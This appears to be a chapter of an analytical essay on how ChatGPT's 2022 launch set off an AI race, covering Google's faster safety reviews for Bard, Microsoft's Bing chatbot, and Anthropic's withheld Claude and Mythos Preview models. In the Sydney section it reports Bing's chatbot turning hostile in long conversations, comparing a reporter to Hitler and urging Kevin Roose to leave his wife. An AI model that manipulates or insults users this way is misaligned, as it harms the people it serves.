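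Whether two weeks of testing was too short depends on how much of ChatGPT was new. OpenAI was already selling close relatives of the underlying model, so it had months of experience with how people misused them. Its announcement, which The Verge (2023) mocked for its modesty, called ChatGPT "a sibling model to InstructGPT", the tuned version of GPT-3. Thirteen days therefore greatly understates how long the model itself had been tested.

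Only the packaging was new. With it, OpenAI opened the model to everyone, without the application reviews it had used for the API. The sprint therefore covered the kind of open-ended use that OpenAI had singled out as risky in those reviews.

Soon after the launch, users found ways around some of the safety features, and critics complained of bias and wrong answers. A longer trial would probably have caught some of the workarounds. It would have done less to fix the errors, because two years later The Verge reported that ChatGPT still wasn't factually reliable.

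### Forecasts and early user numbers

In an internal Slack poll, most employees predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The account of the betting pool mentioned earlier, in which the top guess for the first week was 100,000, comes from one anonymous employee. The pool may have been a separate contest, or perhaps nobody was willing to bet on a million.

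Brockman hosted drinks for the team the night before the launch. He predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times account quoted by New Savanna (2023). Altman seems to have expected more. He said in January 2023 that he would have expected about "one order of magnitude less of everything", which, taken literally, means 100,000 users in the first five days.

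OpenAI's choices before the launch also fit low expectations. They are useful evidence because stories of accidental success are flattering, so people may exaggerate their surprise afterward. Managers told staff not to call the release a product launch. In his announcement, reproduced in Willison (2025), Altman described it as "an early demo" and "very much a research release". On the BG2Pod podcast, Turley said that ChatGPT was free because OpenAI meant to wind it down after a month. OpenAI also hadn't arranged enough computing power to serve millions of users, as it presumably would have if it had expected them. Users in Japan overwhelmed the servers within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep.

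Fedus says the team didn't realize until the next day that the launch was big. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, 20 times the top of the usual range of guesses and 100 times the bottom.

The best-known figure from this period is much less reliable. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer app in history. The number did not come from OpenAI. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a short post about Roose's column, attributes it to Similarweb, which estimates website traffic from data collected by some browser extensions. People who install those extensions may not be typical, and any error in scaling up from them carries over to the total.

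Roose reported a much lower number. Two people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures told him that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after its debut. Willison considers this much more reliable. The sources were closer to the data, but they were anonymous, and Roose's column does not define a "user".

Five million visits a day is about 155 million in January, which works out to about five visits each for 30 million people, or one and a half each for 100 million. The lower average is possible for a novelty, but it would mean that most people looked once and left. The two figures may also measure different things. Using ChatGPT required an account, and the site often turned people away because it was full. Someone who saw only the sign-up page or the error message could count as a visitor in Similarweb's data but not as a user in OpenAI's.

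The lower figure is safer to use, and it still represents unusually fast growth. Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users. The dispute affects whether ChatGPT set a record more than it affects why the race began, because 30 million users would have been enough to change any competitor's estimate of demand.

### What the board knew

On May 6, 2026, the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California, heard two former directors say that the company had not told its board about ChatGPT in advance (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Helen Toner said in a video deposition that she had found out from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, and she had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Shivon Zilis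 testified in person that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman she raised internally.

Both witnesses had reasons to be critical of Altman. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner voted to fire Altman in November 2023. But they agree on the basic fact, and Altman does not seem to have contradicted it. He testified more generally that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

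Press accounts differ on which release Toner meant when she said she had not known beforehand. Local News Matters (2026) connects her remark to "ChatGPT-4", which was released several months after the original ChatGPT. This is probably a mistake, because Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) and Robertson and colleagues both say she meant the original, and Zilis's similar testimony supports them.

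Altman and Brockman sat on the board, so the directors who didn't know about the launch were those outside the company's management. Leaving them out removed one possible check on the schedule, since a director who heard about the plan in mid-November could have asked what the red team had found. It is hard to tell from the testimony why managers didn't inform them. Zilis called the launch a "massive thing", but she was describing what it became. Managers may have thought it was a minor demo not worth reporting, or they may have been in a hurry or in the habit of telling the board little.

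On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had filed the lawsuit too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint, which concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-making structure, not the launch. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

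### A surprise that was partly preemptive

ChatGPT fits the opening steps of the causal chain well. It packaged a latent capability, and annoyed rivals at larger companies told reporters that the underlying technology was not all that new. It then drew far more users than OpenAI had expected. But if the anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI was already trying to get ahead of a competitor before anyone knew how many people wanted a chatbot. In that case, preemption helped cause the launch, whereas the chain treats preemption as a result of it.

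This is puzzling, because a company that expects 50,000 users gains little by reaching them first. Perhaps the executives worried about losing attention if they were "upstaged" before GPT-4, since attention helps a lab recruit researchers and raise money.

They may also have expected an early release to do very little harm. In the earlier worked example, labs that expect a small market test for 19.1 months. If those labs believed the expected accident cost started at 4 instead of 40, they would release in month 4.4, just as they would in a market ten times larger. A company can plausibly believe this about an old model that it already sells in other forms and plans to withdraw after a month.

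Turley's recollection supports this. He told The Verge that he would not have wanted to release ChatGPT just before a holiday week if he had known it would be a big deal. Because OpenAI expected a small response, releasing it quickly seemed harmless. A more accurate forecast would have given the company stronger reasons both to be first and to prepare, and it is hard to say which would have mattered more.

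The ChatGPT launch did not obviously speed up OpenAI's next major model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the window the company had planned before ChatGPT existed as a product. Any evidence that the launch brought releases forward has to come mainly from competitors, who first needed to learn how popular ChatGPT was.

Altman tried to limit publicity about ChatGPT's growth. In December 2022, days after OpenAI announced that more than a million people had signed up, Brockman tweeted that the number had reached two million. Altman asked him to delete the tweet and said that advertising such rapid growth was unwise, according to two people who saw the exchange. Roose's sources say he was worried about a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations; they don't mention competitors. Deleting one tweet could not have hidden much. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots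 of ChatGPT, and visitors to the site were seeing an error page because it was at capacity. The launch had also coincided with NeurIPS, the leading annual AI research conference. Researchers from competing labs attend it, and people there were soon talking about little else.

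## Google and Microsoft respond, December 2022 to March 2023

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had announced two chatbots, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, but had offered neither as a consumer product. After ChatGPT's launch, Google loosened its safety reviews, according to employees and internal documents. On March 21, 2023, less than four months after that launch, it opened a chatbot called Bard to the public. Microsoft had by then added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It had planned that chatbot months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT explains less of Microsoft's response than of Google's.

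### Why Google held back

Google judged Meena too risky to release, according to three people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today. LaMDA became famous in 2022 because a Google engineer thought it was sentient. That year Google let people try a restricted version through its AI Test Kitchen service.

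Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, explained the restriction in April 2026 on Stripe cofounder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. He said Google had not fully tuned any version of LaMDA with human feedback, and the version he saw was too toxic to release. If so, Google had the latent capability but lacked part of the packaging. But Alphabet knew how to do the tuning, since DeepMind had already trained Sparrow with human feedback.

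Google's executives gave a different reason at the time. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, which extracts a CNBC report, describes a staff meeting in early December 2022 where employees asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity" for Google, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, and that factual errors mattered especially in anything resembling search.

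Billions of people reach the internet through Google's search engine, so a chatbot that gave bad answers could tarnish the company's image and hurt its advertising business, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. Even a good chatbot could hurt advertising, because users who get a direct answer have less reason to look at the ads beside a list of links. The search business was worth $149 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

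Pichai has since said twice that Google would probably have released its chatbot anyway. In 2025 he told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that the release might have come "a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He added that the product still had many issues when ChatGPT came out. On Cheeky Pint he imagined a world in which Google shipped it "nine months later or something like that."

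### The "code red"

Google's first public response was cautious. On December 5, five days after the launch, senior vice president James Manyika told a conference that the company had to be thoughtful about AI's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). At the staff meeting, Dean said the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout. But he also said that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have" (9to5Google, 2022). That remark is unusually direct evidence of a competitor learning from the demand a rival's product revealed.

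Before Christmas, Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency. One executive called the effort make or break for the company's future, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back that month for several meetings on AI strategy. The shift from caution to alarm within about three weeks is consistent with Google reacting to how many people were using ChatGPT, not just to its announcement. But Google's leaders may have been alarmed from the start and not said so publicly.

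Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, soon met with research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council, which reviewed products for safety. He told them to fast-track AI projects because Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, attended. In a recording reviewed by the Times, she summarized Walker's message for her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She also said that some executives intended to maintain safety standards.

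Gennai held her own meeting in December, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. Products still had to score 100% in some categories, such as child safety. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said 80 or 85% might be enough, instead of 99%. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

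In January, the Times reported on an internal Google presentation that described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". Google used it to push the groups that checked whether technology was fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. The company would also look for ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Altman, whose company had prepared ChatGPT in thirteen days, tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He was probably right, since accepting less risk would be unlikely to help Google release products faster.

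Google denied that it had given up on safety. A spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it. The responsible AI team lost at least three people in January, including its head of governance and programs. Google and Alphabet were cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time, so the departures aren't good evidence that they singled the team out.

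### Bard's announcement and release

Pichai told investors in early February that a public release was coming very soon, Fortune (2023) reported. On February 6 he announced Bard, one day before Microsoft planned to unveil its new Bing, according to Search Engine Land. Google had brought forward only an announcement, so the move seems to fit the undercutting argument only in part. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that "trusted testers" would get Bard first and the public would follow in the coming weeks.

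Alphabet's shares still fell sharply after Google's promotional video showed Bard making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). This seems to support Dean's warning about reputational risk, since ChatGPT made errors for months without a comparable penalty for OpenAI. However, investors may have been reacting partly to Microsoft's new search engine, which they had also just seen.

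That week, an employee working on AI at Google told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its project timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly." At a staff meeting on March 2, someone complained that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy." Pichai disagreed, saying that Google had been working on AI for a long time. That was true of the research, but it didn't explain the timing of the product. Asked about the embarrassing demonstration, Jack Krawczyk, who led Bard, said that Google had not launched Bard and was still testing it.

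Employees who tested Bard found faults. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba-diving answers could cause serious injury or death. In February, an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" drew nearly 7,000 views, and many readers agreed that the chatbot got simple facts wrong. Other employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg had no systematic comparison to show who was right.

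The most serious dispute is about a risk evaluation in March. People familiar with the process said that two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release, and that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Insurance Journal also reports that she overruled the reviewers. Gennai told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

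In her quoted replies, Gennai doesn't deny removing the recommendation, and her explanation suggests she thought it didn't belong in the document. The accounts do conflict over whether she made the risks look smaller, which outsiders could judge only by comparing the document's two versions. In both accounts, the reviewers who had assessed Bard's dangers had no power to stop it.

Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who signed up for it. Two Google vice presidents announced the launch in *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), which called Bard "an early experiment" and included an example in which it got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. Google capped the number of exchanges in each conversation. Microsoft had imposed a similar cap on Bing a few weeks earlier, after an embarrassing launch, so Google benefited from launching second.

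### What Microsoft had planned before ChatGPT

Microsoft knew much more than Google did about OpenAI's work. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more in 2021. On January 23, 2023, it announced a further "multibillion dollar investment" that, according to Microsoft (2023), let each company independently sell products based on the resulting technology. OpenAI (2023) said the money would help it continue its independent research. Microsoft did not disclose the amount (DW, *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI*, 2023), but Fortune put it at $10 billion. ChatGPT may have affected the final terms, but if the filing by Musk's lawyers is right, the companies had been negotiating since summer 2022.

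Work on the chatbot was also well under way. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that a small group at the company had started using OpenAI's new technology early in the summer of 2022. He said the technology was advancing so fast that developments they had expected around 2033 seemed likely to arrive in 2023. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft search executive, wrote in *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI shared its next-generation model that summer, and that seeing it inspired his team to build it into Bing. The timing and the description match GPT-4. Microsoft learned what the technology could do months before the public's demand for a chatbot became clear.

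Microsoft employees also raised objections before ChatGPT launched. Around May 2022, ethicists and others warned in several documents that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking, according to Communications Today. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided over the summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October, Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team, which was racing to launch. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that six years of preparation had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully."

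None of this shows when Microsoft had intended to release the chatbot. ChatGPT changed little if Microsoft had already planned on February 2023, but if the plan was for the following summer, the new Bing may have lost several months of testing because of ChatGPT.

### Sydney

Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7 as a limited preview with a waiting list, and said it would expand to millions of people within weeks. It described the underlying model as more powerful than ChatGPT and said it had built in safeguards against harmful content. Some of the work on safeguards had started the previous summer, when a team began studying how OpenAI's technology behaved without added protections.

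The chatbot, codenamed Sydney internally, soon became hostile in some long conversations. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade Kevin Roose of The New York Times to divorce his wife. According to GeekWire, Roose wrote that the encounter unsettled him so much he couldn't sleep afterward. Microsoft said the problems tended to occur in sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model.

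Within about two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. Its *The new Bing & Edge* explains that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon raised the limits to ten exchanges per session and 120 a day, by which time Bing had reached 100 million daily users, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

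Microsoft capped conversation length within days of the bad publicity. The fix was simple, and Microsoft could presumably have made it before launch if it had known about the problem, which makes Sydney's release look rushed. Ribas offered a different explanation, writing that Microsoft had learned more from two weeks of real use than from several months in the lab. Companies often use this argument to defend early release, but it could also mean that the lab tests were poor. Testers who asked only one or two questions at a time, as people often do with a search engine, would have missed problems that appeared in conversations of fifteen or more questions.

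More time might not have been enough. According to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, Microsoft had tested Sydney with users in India since late 2021, and in November 2022 some of them reported that it was rude in almost the same way the new Bing later was. The earliest tests must have used an older model, since OpenAI didn't share the new one until summer 2022. Still, users had described the problem about three months before the launch. Either the reports didn't reach the right people or Microsoft didn't think they were serious enough to act on.

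### What the launch changed

There is strong evidence that ChatGPT's launch changed Google's review procedure. Walker's instruction, Gennai's lower scores and the Green Lane all appeared within weeks of the launch, and Google's employees linked the hurry to it. The launch also led Google to accept more risk, at least for bias, although its standard for child safety did not change.

The effect of ChatGPT's launch on Google's release date is less certain. Bard became public 111 days after ChatGPT. If Google would have released a chatbot "a few months" after ChatGPT anyway, as Pichai said in 2025, the launch barely changed the date. If his 2026 remark meant nine months after ChatGPT, Google would have waited until about the end of August 2023, and the launch brought Bard forward by five months. He was speaking loosely both times, and had an interest in denying that Google had missed its chance.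 In December 2022 he told employees that Google had "a lot" planned for 2023, but ChatGPT was out by then. Without a schedule from before the launch, the unnamed employee's statement that timelines were accelerated is better evidence than Pichai's estimates, though the employee didn't say by how much.

Microsoft had already planned most of the new Bing, including the model and the decision to build a chatbot. The clearest sign of changed attitudes there is a March 2023 email in which Sam Schillace, a technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He wrote that being first to market was enough to win in the long run, and that a lead of a few weeks was sometimes decisive. He sent the email after Bing's launch, so it isn't evidence of why Microsoft chose February. His prediction has also held up poorly in at least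 one respect, since Gemini, the successor to Google's Bard, reached more than a quarter of chatbot users by 2026 even though Microsoft had released its chatbot six weeks before Google.

### Protecting search or avoiding harm

The replacement effect makes an established company reluctant to sell a product that would reduce its existing profits. This fits Google's conduct both before and after ChatGPT's launch. While nobody else offered a popular chatbot, Google could protect its search advertising by keeping LaMDA inside the company. Once ChatGPT was out and Microsoft was preparing a chatbot for Bing, holding back no longer protected much, so Google had a reason to hurry.

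Google had already used language models in search. Pichai said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that two of them, BERT and MUM, had produced some of the biggest jumps in search quality. Dean described the company's models as working "under the covers". They improved search, which earned Google's advertising money, without competing with it.

Caution about its reputation alone would also have led Google to wait before November 2022 and move soon afterward. A model that helps interpret search queries can't insult anyone or state false facts in Google's name, while a chatbot can do both. ChatGPT then made such errors less damaging by showing that millions of people would use an unreliable chatbot. Pichai said in 2025 that the launch had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted."

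Concern for users' safety explains why Google waited to release a chatbot but not why it then hurried, since ChatGPT's popularity did not make Bard's advice on landing a plane any less dangerous.

Google's decision to keep Bard separate from search is just as ambiguous. Bard had its own website, with a button for checking answers on Google, and Krawczyk told employees that "Bard is not search." The separation preserved the search pages that carried advertisements, but it also kept Bard's mistakes out of the product people relied on for facts.

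Google's delay in releasing its image generator, Imagen, is slight evidence that the company was being cautious. In February 2023, months after Stable Diffusion became popular, Pichai listed Imagen among the technologies that Google was still working to bring into its products. Image generators pose no obvious threat to search advertising, so the replacement effect doesn't explain the delay.

Bureaucracy may have mattered too. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers had trouble getting access to its most advanced models. They often explored ideas with other companies' models first, then looked for a way to get projects approved at Google. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" coming from the emergency.

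## Anthropic holds models back, 2022 and 2026

Like Google, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot in 2022, but it had no search business to protect. It says it waited because it feared starting a race. In April 2026 it withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public, this time because the model was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into computers.

### The first Claude

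According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when the company was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, knew that releasing Claude could bring fame and fortune but decided to keep testing it internally. ChatGPT came out about three months later.

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to make such systems safe, NDTV reported. He said OpenAI's launch had started the race anyway, so Anthropic could release its own model. It did so on March 14, 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT and a week before Google opened Bard. Fear of starting a race explains why Anthropic waited before ChatGPT's launch, but not why it waited another 104 days afterward. It may have needed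 that time to finish testing, or to build a product that could serve the public.

Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said it probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates the loss at billions of dollars. Both judgments assume that Claude would have been a hit, which is far from certain given how Meta's chatbots and OpenAI's prototype had fared that year. Anthropic still became one of the leading labs. By June 2026 it was preparing to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to The Next Web.

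### What a silent delay can signal

Many people concerned with AI safety took the delay as proof that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, and Perrigo reports that it gave Amodei more credibility with them than Altman had. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, makes a more formal version of this argument. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor.

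The report defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or breaks its word. The price can be political, reputational or monetary. The report lists four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when a company builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with a promise to keep submitting to inspections.
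- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classified Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because the company kept giving up revenue it could not recover. They thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke.

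The cost of delaying a model matters because a careless company can claim to be careful. Suppose a delay costs a company D, and a reputation for caution is worth B to it because it helps with recruiting, regulators and some investors. A careless company delays only if B is greater than D. A careful company also values avoiding a race at C, so it delays if B + C is greater than D. The delay therefore distinguishes the two only when D is between B and B + C. Below that range, careless companies also delay for the sake of their reputation, and above it even careful companies don't delay.

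The relevant cost is the one Anthropic expected when it decided, whereas the billions were estimated after ChatGPT had revealed the demand. If Anthropic's forecasts were as low as those of OpenAI's employees, it knowingly gave up much less than it ended up losing. However, if it feared that a launch would start an arms race, it must have expected at least its competitors to take notice.

Hardly anyone could observe the delay while it was happening. To most outsiders in the fall of 2022, a lab holding back a finished chatbot looked the same as a lab that didn't have one. Anthropic's employees knew about the delay, and perhaps some investors and people at other labs did too. The delay couldn't reassure competitors or set an example for them until Anthropic disclosed it.

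Secrecy makes the delay somewhat better evidence of sincerity in hindsight, since Anthropic could not be sure of getting credit for it. But a company that discloses a delay afterward chooses how to explain it, and outsiders can't verify why the model was held back, even if they might be able to verify that it existed. Anthropic also had not made a public promise that it would have been punished for breaking, so the case fits CSET's own definition rather loosely.

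A signal can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and describes two problems that seem to apply to companies as well. An actor's restraint while it is weak is little evidence of what it will do when it is strong, because it will then have more to gain from breaking its word. Its aims can also change, either because new people take over or because the same people come to want different things.

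Anthropic's position soon changed, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Some early supporters had believed that Anthropic would never be the first to release a model that advanced the frontier. Employees have reportedly described avoiding such releases as a priority at the time, not a commitment. Anthropic had not published a rule on this, so both sides could be sincere.

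### Whether the delay bought time

Amodei thinks "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision. ChatGPT launched about three months after Anthropic finished training Claude, so the delay postponed the race by at most about three months, and by less if Claude needed more work before release. It didn't postpone the race at all if an unknown startup's chatbot would have attracted too few users to alarm Google.

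Some people in AI safety circles have another explanation for why the delay failed. They suspect that people at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude, were impressed, and developed ChatGPT largely in response. One proponent called this a best guess but gave it only about a 30% chance of being true.

The strong version of this theory fits the record poorly, because OpenAI's team was already working on a chat interface months before Anthropic finished training Claude. A weaker version, in which word of Claude affected only the timing, is more plausible. It fits the anonymous accounts of OpenAI's fear of being upstaged and would explain the sudden two-week sprint. But nobody has said on the record what OpenAI knew about Claude, or when.

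If the weaker version is right, OpenAI had learned that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that Anthropic didn't intend to go first. This is the worst combination for preventing a race. In the preemption models, a lab hurries because it expects a rival to move, so a believable public promise to wait might have calmed OpenAI more than secrecy did. OpenAI might also have concluded from such a promise that the market was unclaimed.

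Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. On that view, Anthropic could not have changed what OpenAI wanted to do by holding back on its own. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the incentives so that "there is no prisoner's dilemma." He suspected that the delay was right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut."

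### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because this ability can help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, Anthropic decided to give defenders a head start.

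The stated reason differs from the one in 2022. Anthropic was worried about what other people would do with the model, and the system card's explanation does not mention a race. A footnote adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main set of safety rules, did not require the restriction. Under that policy, the company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Management chose the restriction at its own discretion, so competitors can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do with the next model.

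Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic that could use the model, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Their contracts limited them to cybersecurity work. The model cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

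Two of the partners, Google and Microsoft, compete with Anthropic, so the companies best placed to copy the model's success had access to it while the public did not. They could test it on their own code, and would learn more from that than from a demonstration.

A model can be in use while it is withheld from the public. Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version since February 24, after a 24-hour internal review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's systems. The release lag, the time during which rivals can't observe a model, could have lasted six weeks, but it lasted about 30 days because drafts of a blog post leaked on March 26. A few unauthorized people reportedly gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

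In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted its users to have models of the same class. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the security risks were credible and the extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

The 2026 restriction was a much clearer signal than the 2022 delay, because everyone could see that the model existed and that Anthropic wasn't selling it widely. But it was less clear that the restriction hurt Anthropic. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is striking publicity for its developer, and Anthropic could still charge some of the world's largest companies to use the model.

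### What competitors did next

OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.4-Cyber a week later, on April 14. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026) describes it as a version of OpenAI's latest flagship model tuned for defensive security work. OpenAI initially offered it to a limited set of organizations because it was more permissive than the ordinary model. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), by the following week the company was briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States and four allies, so they could sign up for access.

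Only part of this can have been a direct reply to Anthropic. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI was extending a program it had started in February, two months before the Mythos announcement, which gives users easier access to its models for security work if they prove their identity. In a week, OpenAI could have moved up an announcement or tuned an existing model, but it could not have trained a new one.

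OpenAI also kept releasing general models. It launched GPT-5.5, which it called its smartest yet, around April 23, and began a limited preview of a separate cybersecurity version on May 7, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI restricted its most permissive security models much as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but it released its main product to the public about two weeks after Anthropic had held back its own best model. The dates alone can't show whether Anthropic's announcement affected OpenAI's schedule.

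Withholding the model may have attracted at least one new competitor. The French lab Mistral reportedly began developing its own security model after European banks failed to get access to Mythos. Competitors learn from a restricted release that a capability exists and that some customers who want it can't get it. But they don't learn how many ordinary people would use the product, as they did from ChatGPT's launch.

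On June 9, only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. The US government forced its withdrawal for a few weeks that month. The Next Web reports that four days before the release, Anthropic had published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown among the leading labs. The paper did not propose that any lab pause alone.

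### The case for frequent releases

OpenAI has long argued that holding models back can itself be dangerous. Its early 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends deploying a series of gradually more powerful systems on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Each release gives the company and the public experience while mistakes are still tolerable. Without that experience, society might meet a very powerful system all at once and have only "one shot to get it right." The blogger Scott Alexander, summarizing the argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, notes that people can also think more usefully about unemployment or misinformation when they have real AI systems in front of them.

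The full essay, reposted as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, also argues for starting early. If AGI arrives soon, there will be less of a "compute overhang", computing power that nobody has yet used for AI. A large overhang could let a new system improve abruptly once someone used that hardware. With a smaller overhang, progress should be slower once AI gets close to human level, and researchers would have more time to solve safety problems as they appeared.

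The events of 2022 support part of this. Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had all kept chatbots from the general public, so most people encountered several years of progress at once when ChatGPT appeared. Amodei has described the unreleased Claude as a "one-time overhang." If the public had been able to use LaMDA in 2021, ChatGPT would have seemed like a smaller step.

But OpenAI had followed something close to its own advice with GPT-3, and the surprise came anyway. Frequent releases to specialists reduce surprises about capability but do little to prevent a surprise about demand, like the one that made Google hurry.

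The argument also leaves out the effect of releases on the pace of progress. A popular release attracts money and competitors, so the next steps may be just as small but come closer together, leaving less time to adapt to each one. The argument about computing power has the same problem, because racing to use up spare hardware is a poor way to avoid an overhang if the race pays for much more hardware. ChatGPT set off a wave of investment, and much of that money went into building larger models. In 2024 Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million, and said the trend pointed to about $10 billion within two generations.

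How much a company should learn in public also depends on how much harm its mistakes could do. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile, it mainly hurt Microsoft's reputation. If a company released a model that can break into hospitals' computers, attackers could do serious harm before the company learned anything from the release. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it restricted its own cybersecurity models. Anthropic's plan to test safeguards on a weaker Opus model first closely resembles what OpenAI's essay recommends. By 2026 the two companies differed more in what they said about releasing dangerous capabilities than in how they released them.

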